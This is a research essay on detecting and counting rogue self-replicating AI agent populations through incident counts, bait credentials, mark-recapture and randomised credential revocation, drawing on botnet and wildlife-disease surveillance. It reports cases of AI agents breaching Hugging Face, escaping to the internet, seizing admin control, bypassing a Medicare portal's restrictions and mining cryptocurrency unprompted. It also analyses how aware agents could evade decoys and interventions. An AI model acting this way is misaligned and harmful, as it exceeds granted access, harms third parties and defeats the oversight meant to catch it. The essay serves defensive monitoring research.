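A result of 12 out of 20 could also mean either that each agent has a 60% chance of detection every time, or that the probe always catches 60% of agents and never catches the other 40%. In the second case, if all copies in a population behave alike, four probes are no better than one and the probability of absence stays at 0.71. Running each test agent several times before deploying the probe would show which case applies.

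Rossow and colleagues provide a rare calibration on real infections. They used two methods to find bots, one of which could confirm that certain machines were infected. They report that the other method found between 87% and 98.5% of these confirmed bots. (For one network, the text reports 92% but the published counts give 70%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.) But they could confirm only bots that accepted incoming connections, and 60% to 87% of the bots they listed did not. The high detection rates may not apply to those bots, just as results from cooperative test agents may not apply to agents that hide.

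Defenders can reduce this problem by including test agents that expect surveillance and basing their claims on the lowest sensitivity they measure. Even this gives no guarantee, since a real lineage may be warier than any test agent.

### Marking agents to estimate their number

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second sample. Bait credentials could serve as marks for replicators. The defender plants a different fake key in each location, and an agent that takes one carries it from then on. Investigators later check which agents on a sample of hijacked machines hold a planted key.

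Let *M* be the number of marked agents, *C* the number in the later sample and *R* the number in that sample that carry a mark. If marked agents are as likely to turn up as any others, their share of the sample should equal their share of the whole population *N*:

$$\frac{R}{C} = \frac{M}{N} \quad\text{so}\quad N = \frac{MC}{R}$$

If 40 agents are marked and a later sample of 50 includes 10 of them, the estimated total is 200. This estimate is imprecise even if every assumption holds. The later sample could easily have included 7 or 14 marked agents by chance, which would have given an estimate of 286 or 143.

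An agent that discovers it has taken bait may become more careful. Suppose there are 200 agents, and the later search finds a quarter of the unmarked ones but only an eighth of the marked ones. It should find 40 of the 160 unmarked agents and 5 of the 40 marked ones, which raises the estimate to 40 × 45 / 5, or 360, 80% more than the true population. If marked agents were instead twice as likely to be found as unmarked ones, perhaps because they are careless, the estimate would fall to 120.

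Agents that never take bait cause a different error. If there are 100 of these in addition to the agents already counted, and the later search also relies on bait, it misses all 100 and the estimate stays at 200. If the later search finds every kind of agent equally well, it should find 75 agents, 10 of them marked, which gives the correct estimate of 300. The later search should therefore use a method that does not depend on bait, such as owners' chance discoveries of software on their machines.

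Replicators also raise a problem that animals don't, because a copy may inherit its parent's key. Suppose every agent copies itself once between the two samples, growing the population from 200 to 400. If the copies inherit the keys, a fifth of the agents are still marked and the formula gives 200, the size at the time of marking. If they don't, only a tenth are marked and the formula gives 400, the size at the time of the second sample. A defender who doesn't know whether copies inherit keys could be wrong by a factor of two, and by much more if the population grows faster.

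### What botnet researchers learned about counting

Nobody has tried these methods on AI replicators, but researchers have spent two decades trying to count botnets. Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues showed early on that different definitions of a botnet's size give widely different figures. Two such definitions are the footprint, which is the number of machines infected over some period, and the live population, which is the number connected at the same time.

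The most complete count came from *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009), which describes the takeover of Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details. Each bot used the date to calculate a list of web domains and contacted them in turn until one gave a valid reply. The researchers worked out the calculation and registered some domains that the criminals had not registered in advance. For ten days in early 2009, the bots reported to the researchers' server.

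The bots also sent an identifier based on each machine's hard disk, so the researchers could compare the number of machines with the number of internet addresses, the only count most studies have. They counted 182,800 machines and 1,247,642 addresses. Internet providers regularly give customers new addresses, and one machine used 694 in ten days. Comparing countries by address count was also misleading, since Germany had twice as many addresses as the United States but fewer than half as many infected machines.

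Over short periods, the number of addresses was a good estimate of the number of machines. Bots contacted the server every 20 minutes, and the two hourly counts differed by only 1.3% on average. About 49,000 machines were connected at any one time. The figures of about 49,000, about 183,000 and over 1.2 million therefore all describe the same botnet, and only the last is a bad estimate of the number of machines.

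Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, later found a way to correct for changing addresses. If an address lasts for a time *d* and researchers watch for a time *T*, then *A* addresses correspond to about

$$H = A \times \frac{d}{d+T}$$

machines. With addresses that last one day and a week of observation, each machine appears under eight addresses on average, because the week usually starts partway through the life of the first one. The full method uses measured address lifetimes for each internet provider and gives a confidence interval. Böck and colleagues estimate that it was 52% and 69% more accurate than the best earlier techniques for two real botnets over 28 days.

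In November 2012, Rossow and colleagues compared two ways of finding bots over 24 hours and found that searching for them was less effective than getting them to make contact. Their crawler requested a list of other bots from each bot it could reach, then contacted those bots and repeated the process. Their sensors were machines they had added to the bots' own lists three weeks earlier so that bots would contact them.

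| Botnet | Addresses found by crawler | Addresses found by sensor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 912,090 | 40.8 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 95,809 | 45.3 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 | 3.0 |
| ZeroAccess, largest of four networks | 350,436 | 443,039 | 1.3 |

Sality bots gave out only one address per request, and only addresses of bots that accept incoming connections, so the crawler missed nearly all the bots. Zeus automatically blocked anyone who contacted its bots too often, which forced the researchers to slow down. The sensors avoided both obstacles because bots had to contact their neighbours, including the sensors, to stay in the network.

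The sensors and the Torpig takeover both began with an intervention and then collected data passively. They worked because every bot needed its neighbours or its server. Replicators may not communicate with each other, so defenders would have to look for something else the replicators need, such as rented processors or an outside model.

The Sality figures also allow a mark–recapture estimate, which Rossow and colleagues did not make. The crawler and the sensor had 19,583 addresses in common. If we treat the crawler's 22,351 addresses as marked, the formula gives a total of about 1.04 million, so the sensor would have missed only about 12%. This estimate is probably too low because the two samples weren't independent. The researchers announced their sensors to bots that accept incoming connections, which the crawler could also find. Address changes raise the estimate, because a machine that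 gets a new address between the two samples looks unmarked. A stolen key would be a better mark than an address, since it stays with the agent when the agent moves.

A more recent takeover shows that a defender's count can change because more or fewer machines contact the defender's server. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* describes a botnet of Android television boxes. In December 2025 XLab took control of one of the domains that the boxes contacted for instructions, and saw about 1.36 million addresses on 3 December. The next day somebody else shut down other parts of the botnet's control system. Boxes that had lost their usual server tried XLab's, and the count rose to 1.83 million. The operators then gave the boxes a new list of servers, and the count dropped to about 200,000 a day.

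We can't infer much about the number of infected boxes from either change. The first intervention exposed boxes that XLab had not been able to see, and the operators' response hid most of them again. There was also no control group, so ordinary daily variation may explain part of the rise. XLab concludes that the botnet had more than 1.8 million devices. It explains why it could not see every device, but the number of addresses seen in a day can also exceed the number of devices, as it did with Torpig. Such figures also deserve some caution because, as eWeek's *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses* reports, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sees a lot of incentive to exaggerate them.

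### Harm to other people

Interventions affect people who have nothing to do with replicators. If one leaked key in 50 still runs a legitimate service, revoking 10,000 keys breaks 200 services, some of which may be very important. Stone-Gross and colleagues could have sent the Torpig bots an empty configuration file, which might have stopped some of the attacks on bank customers. They decided against it because they could not predict how it would affect infected machines in places such as hospitals.

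The control group also raises an ethical problem, since its members keep credentials that defenders know to be unsafe. Revoking credentials in a random order is easier to justify than keeping a permanent control group. Organisations can rarely revoke everything at once, so some networks have to wait anyway, and drawing lots for the order is easy. Each network then serves as a control only until its turn. No network stays exposed solely for the experiment, though the defender has less time to observe slow responses.

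Small trials also limit the damage. Rossow and colleagues isolated only individual bots because breaking up a whole botnet is nearly impossible to reverse and would have stopped them from observing it.

### Who may intervene

An organisation can revoke its own keys, and a cloud company can change its conditions as far as its contracts allow. Neither has a general right to enter someone else's server, even to look for a key that an agent stole from them. Mark–recapture therefore depends on cooperation from the machines' owners or the police. Stone-Gross and colleagues note that only law enforcement agencies can seize the computers that control a botnet. The researchers followed published legal and ethical principles and worked with the FBI, but one of their registrars still suspended a domain after an abuse complaint. They needed several days to find out whom to contact at another registrar.

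Defenders who don't coordinate can also mistake each other for the target. In the Torpig data, the researchers found 114 machines that seemed to belong to other researchers or curious outsiders and removed them from the count. This barely changed the total of about 182,800 bots, but the same 114 machines would more than triple a count of 50 replicators.

### What agents learn from a probe

Every intervention gives the other side information. The Torpig takeover ended after ten days, when the criminals changed how bots calculated their domains. Kimwolf's operators responded to repeated shutdowns by publishing their server addresses through a blockchain, which no domain company can switch off. Unit 42, a security research group, describes a later version with several layers of backup designed to survive shutdowns. People made these changes, but agents that inherit notes from earlier copies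 could adapt similarly, and perhaps faster.

Random timing keeps an agent from predicting the next probe, but not from learning what the probes test. An agent that has had two leaked keys revoked may conclude that leaked keys are risky and stop using them. Defenders can make this less likely by hiding probes among changes that companies make anyway, such as routine password resets.

If agents learn, their response to each round of revocations will shrink. In the example with 200 networks, the 7 cases caused by replicators might fall to 3 or 4 in the next round and to 2 in the one after. The same decline would occur if the population had halved each time. Tightening access to rented compute could help to distinguish learning from a shrinking population, if the defender has already measured the response to it. A population that has shrunk should respond less to both interventions, while one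 that has only learned to avoid leaked keys still needs processors and should respond to tighter compute access as strongly as before.

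## Both methods applied to the same case

Nobody has used incident counts, decoys and interventions against the same population of AI replicators. The closest real evidence comes from cases where people discovered individual agents acting without permission. None of these agents belonged to an established population, but the cases show which signals people noticed and how long that took.

### How three known cases came to light

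Hugging Face discovered the July 2026 intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it found the break-in by connecting several of them. The agents had got in on Saturday 11 July. Writing on Thursday 16 July, the company said it had detected them "earlier this week", so detection took between two and five days. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on.

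MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents took 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one. The volume of activity made the attack harder to reconstruct but probably easier to notice. An agent that took ten actions a day would have produced far fewer alerts to connect.

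OpenAI had earlier evidence and did not recognise its importance. It reports that around 26 May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to a hacking evaluation and said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed a software store, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff fixed the known flaws and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

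On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems finally led the company to the intrusion. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. This was nine days after the break-in and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. METR (2026) independently investigated the agents' behaviour but did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, so this account of the alerts relies on OpenAI's own statements.

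The Australian case took much longer to detect. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out on 11 August, while reviewing past misaligned activity by its models, and emailed a public inbox at the responsible agency on 10 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

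The third case comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with Alibaba. A cloud firewall flagged what looked like cryptocurrency mining traffic from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the alerts recurred, they compared the alert times with their training logs and found that their own agent was responsible, although nobody had told it to mine.

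| Case | Who noticed | Signal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face | Several connected security alerts | 2 to 5 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI | Unusual activity in its own systems, then matching credentials | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Review of past model activity | 54 days, and 84 until it told the agency |
| Unauthorised mining | Alibaba Cloud and the training team | Firewall alerts, then matching training logs | Not published |

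All of these are passive discoveries, but the table includes only detected cases, so it cannot show how many passive monitoring misses. It also makes delays look too short. For example, a list of known cases made on 1 August would have left out the Medicare breach, which was already six weeks old.

In the Medicare and Alibaba cases, people identified the agent from its developer's records. An agent running on hijacked machines leaves no such records. Its victims might notice something wrong, as Hugging Face did, but could struggle to find out what had attacked them.

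The cases provide little evidence of how often decoys fail, because no published account mentions one that the agents did not trigger. Bait credentials should have worked well against the Hugging Face agents. OpenAI reports that agents used a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May and six more on 26 May. On 10 July, an agent found another 14 in a public dataset and checked what they could do. If one of the credentials used in May had been bait, its owner would have received an alert more than six weeks before the break-in. The alert would have shown only that somebody had tried a leaked key, which human criminals often do. OpenAI could have compared the alert with its own records, but the owner would first have had to suspect OpenAI.

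### When finding victims works better than sampling

Some of the best evidence for passive monitoring comes from simulated outbreaks of African swine fever in wild boar. *Evaluation of the Efficiency of Active and Passive Surveillance* (Gervasi, Marcon and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways to detect these outbreaks. In passive surveillance, authorities test boar that people find sick or dead, while in active surveillance they test boar that hunters shoot. The simulation assumed that people find 10% of carcasses and that hunters shoot 40% of the population each year.

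| Boar in the population | Outbreaks found within 100 days from carcasses | From hunting | Average day of first detection from carcasses | From hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 43% | 41 | 78 |
| 400 | 100% | 87% | 24 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99% | 15 | 35 |

Searching for carcasses works so well because the disease kills 95% of the boar it infects, usually within days. Hunters have only about five days to shoot an infected boar, and at the simulated hunting rate its chance of being shot in that time is about 0.5%. Its carcass then has a 10% chance of being found. In the population of 100, people found an average of 6.9 infected carcasses in the first 100 days, while hunters shot an average of 0.7 infected boar. At those rates, it is very unlikely that people will find no infected carcasses in that period, but about as likely as not that hunters will shoot no infected boar.

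Whether this applies to AI replicators depends on how often they cause harm that a victim notices and correctly reports. The Hugging Face intrusion caused such harm, since the damage was large and the victim investigated it. The Medicare breach was more like the polio infections in Nigeria that caused no paralysis and so didn't appear in counts of paralysis cases.

The result depends heavily on lethality. By a rough calculation, if the disease infected the same number of boar but killed 5% of them instead of 95%, the 6.9 carcasses would fall to about 0.36. The chance of finding at least one would then be about 30%, less than the 43% for hunting. Hunting would probably do better than 43%, since the surviving boar would stay infected for longer. Agents that hijack spare processors without disturbing the owner could easily cause noticeable harm in as small a share of cases.

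The advantage of testing carcasses also shrinks as the boar population falls. In the last year of Gervasi and colleagues' eight-year simulation, each method detected the disease only about 20% of the time. Hunting did better in some scenarios with few boar and little disease, but both methods usually missed it. Passive surveillance is therefore least useful when a programme most needs it, after most of the infected animals are gone.

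Hunting is also an imperfect stand-in for decoys, because hunters sample boars whether or not the boars approach them, while a decoy detects only agents that approach it. Inspecting randomly chosen machines would be closer to hunting. The simulation gives a good reason to take victims' reports seriously, but it doesn't show that incident counts are better than decoys.

### Three explanations for the same silence

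Suppose defenders have traced a replicator population and removed every copy they could find. Some months later, they want to know whether any survived. They consider three hypotheses: replicators are absent, present and unaware of the surveillance, or present and aware of it. The numbers in this example are invented.

Incidents attributed to replicators have fallen by 90%, and no decoy has recorded a contact that leads to a replicator. When the defenders revoke leaked credentials at randomly chosen organisations, they see no more movement there than at the organisations not chosen.

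| | Absent | Present and unaware | Present and aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the fall in the count | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Probability of silent decoys | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Probability of no response to the intervention | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Product of the four numbers | 0.3386 | 0.0006 | 0.0576 |
| Final probability | 0.853 | 0.002 | 0.145 |

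By Bayes' theorem, each final probability is the product above it divided by the sum of the three products, which is 0.3968. The calculation assumes the observations are independent once we know which hypothesis is true.

The evidence lowers the probability of an unaware population from 30% to 0.2%, but an aware population is still about 15% likely.

| Evidence used | Absent | Present and unaware | Present and aware |
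|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Incident count only | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Decoys only | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Intervention only | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Decoys and intervention | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.85 | 0.002 | 0.15 |

The falling count and the silent decoys are each good evidence against careless agents. Each also makes an aware population slightly more likely than it was at the start, because some of the probability removed from careless agents shifts to careful ones. Only the intervention, taken alone, makes an aware population less likely.

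The likelihood ratios for absence against awareness measure how much each observation contributes. The ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for the count, 0.99/0.8 = 1.24 for the decoys and 0.95/0.4 = 2.4 for the intervention. Their product is about 4.4. For absence against an unaware population, the combined ratio is more than 400.

The intervention's ratio depends on the 40% chance that an aware population shows no response. This is the least certain number in the example, and nobody has measured it for replicators.

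| Chance that an aware population shows no response | Absent | Present and aware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

In the last row, an aware population is no more likely to respond than an absent one, so the intervention cannot distinguish the two. To reach the 95% that many eradication programmes require, the chance of no response must be below about 12%. A single intervention cannot meet that standard if there is a 30% chance that the population never uses leaked credentials, as in the earlier example.

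The assumption that the three observations are independent is another weak point. An aware population that keeps its visible activity low may also tend to avoid decoys and wait out interventions. In the extreme case, every aware population that shows no response also produces the other two observations. The chance of all three is then 0.4, rather than 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.19. The probability of absence falls from 0.85 to 0.74, even though the individual likelihoods are unchanged.

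The defenders' best next step also depends on how independent the new evidence would be of the old. Another month of silent decoys would raise the probability of absence from 0.85 to 0.88 at most, and by less if the population has already learned to recognise the decoys. An intervention that affects a different resource, such as rented processors, would raise it to 0.93 if its likelihoods were the same as the first intervention's and independent of them. If the defenders instead revoke leaked credentials again, and 0.3 of the 0.4 comes from populations that never use such credentials, the probability rises only to about 0.88.

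### How the methods compare

| | Incident counts | Decoys | Randomised interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Wherever a victim notices and reports harm | Places where defenders have put decoys | Agents that depend on the affected resource |
| Delay | Days to months after the act | Minutes after contact, but contact may never come | Up to the defender, though agents can wait |
| False alarms | Many, because publicity and other attackers also raise the count | Few inside an organisation, constant on the open internet | Some, because criminals also react to lost access |
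| Cost | Low while victims do the noticing | A few thousand dollars to tens of millions | Disruption to legitimate users, and cooperation between many organisations |
| Loss of value under selection | High if quiet agents survive and multiply | Moderate if defenders remove the agents that touch decoys | Lower, unless survivors use other resources |
| Loss of value under strategy | High if agents can drop visible acts cheaply | High for silence, lower for contacts | Lower, because ignoring lost access slows growth |

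The ratings under selection and strategy are judgements based on the models in earlier sections, not measurements. Incident counts are rated worst on both, but they can reveal attacks in places where defenders didn't think to put a decoy.

Passive monitoring is cheap when it only collects reports that people already make, but finding enough cases for a lack of positive results to be informative is expensive. *Changes in Estimating the Wild Boar Carcasses Sampling Effort* (Cappai, Baldi and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for boar carcasses near the border between France and Belgium that took 2,769 hours and cost more than €250,000. It found six carcasses, at over €40,000 each. In Sardinia, teams spent 150 hours searching 40 hectares and found two carcasses. Patrols, hunters and other members of the public reported all the others found there between 2019 and 2021.

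People investigating replicators could face similar costs if they examined a sample of hijacked machines before the owners wiped them, since examining each machine might cost more than a simple decoy.

### A falling count with steady decoy contacts

The two methods can disagree, and the disagreement is informative. In an earlier example, reports fell from 100 a month to 20, and there were three possible explanations. Suppose each agent also has a 5% chance per month of making a decoy contact that investigators can attribute to the population, whatever else it does.

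| | Agents | Expected reports | Expected decoy contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Defenders removed most agents | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Agents multiplied and became twenty times quieter | 4,000 | 20 | 200 |
| People lost interest in reporting | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

If contacts stay at about 50 while reports fall to 20, the defenders have probably not removed most of the agents. The simplest explanation is that people are reporting less. Or the same number of agents may be committing fewer visible acts but still touching decoys.

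The 4,000 quiet agents would fit the steady decoy contacts only if each agent now touched decoys a quarter as often. This could happen, since agents that hide their visible acts may also be warier of decoys. But their wariness would have to keep offsetting the population's growth almost exactly, and several months of steady contacts would make that harder to believe.

Defenders can check for a change in reporting by looking at incidents that replicators do not cause. If counts of misbehaving AI products, such as those from the Loss of Control Observatory, have also fallen by 80%, people have probably lost interest or the analysts' methods have changed. If those counts are steady, the replicators are more likely to have changed their behaviour.

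The argument fails if other visitors cause most of the contacts. If criminals' agents make 40 of the 50 monthly contacts and replicators make only 10, removing 80% of the replicators would lower the total from 50 to 42. Chance alone changes a count of this size by about 7, so defenders could easily miss the drop. They should therefore compare attributed contacts instead of all traffic. Symantec's honeypot, for example, logged a huge number of requests but only one agent like Skynet.

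The opposite pattern, steady reports with falling contacts, suggests that agents have learned to avoid the decoys or that the decoys have stopped working. Sending a known test agent to the decoys can rule out a technical fault. When reports and contacts both fall, the two methods agree, but they would also agree if the agents were aware of the monitoring, so an intervention is most useful in this case.

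### Rules for combining evidence

Defenders should count each event only once. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI held separate evidence about one attack. An analyst who treated the victim's disclosure and OpenAI's alert as two independent signs of rogue agents would have wrongly squared the likelihood ratio. Shared credentials and an account name revealed the connection within a day after OpenAI started looking. Organisations could find such connections sooner by routinely exchanging these identifiers, even when an incident looks minor to each of them.

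Observations that share a cause also need separate treatment. If news of a crackdown makes agents both quieter and warier, a falling incident count and silent decoys are partly the same evidence. If defenders can't estimate this dependence, they can calculate the result once assuming independence and once assuming the strongest plausible dependence, then publish both. In the example with three hypotheses, the results would range from 0.74 to 0.85.

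A lack of detections should count as evidence of absence only after enough searching. Cappai and colleagues apply a strategy that the European Food Safety Authority proposed for declaring an area free of African swine fever. A country must first find and test a minimum number of carcasses without detecting the virus, then do so again at a higher rate. For an infected area in Sardinia with an estimated 21,208 boar, the targets were 10 carcasses in the first phase and 20 in the second. A year without carcass searches would not count towards either target. Defenders against replicators could similarly decide in advance how many hijacked machines they need to examine and how many test agents their decoys must catch.

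In this strategy, a single seropositive subadult (a young boar with antibodies against the virus) returns the country to the start of the first phase. The likely reason is that antibodies in a young boar suggest the virus circulated recently, whereas an old boar may have survived an infection years ago. The rule can cause false restarts, because piglets also inherit antibodies from their mothers, and Cappai and colleagues note that these may last longer than expected. For replicators, the equivalent of the seropositive subadult would be a working copy installed after the clean-up, since an old disk image containing parts of a copy would show only that the population had once been there.

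Restarting after one good find makes sense because a single find can outweigh several observations that point against a population. In the three-hypothesis example, the probability that a population exists is about 15% after the falling count, the silent decoys and the lack of response. Suppose that an owner then replaces a server and investigators find a recent working copy on the old one, along with records of the hijacked machine that installed it. If this find is 40 times as probable with a population as without one, the probability rises to 87%.

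Criminals' agents cause so many unexplained contacts that one alone doesn't justify a restart. It still justifies an investigation, with a deadline and a named person who decides whether to stop whatever might be causing it. OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June and found the evaluation behind the alert, but let it continue. By the time they connected the later evidence, the agents had already been inside another company's systems.
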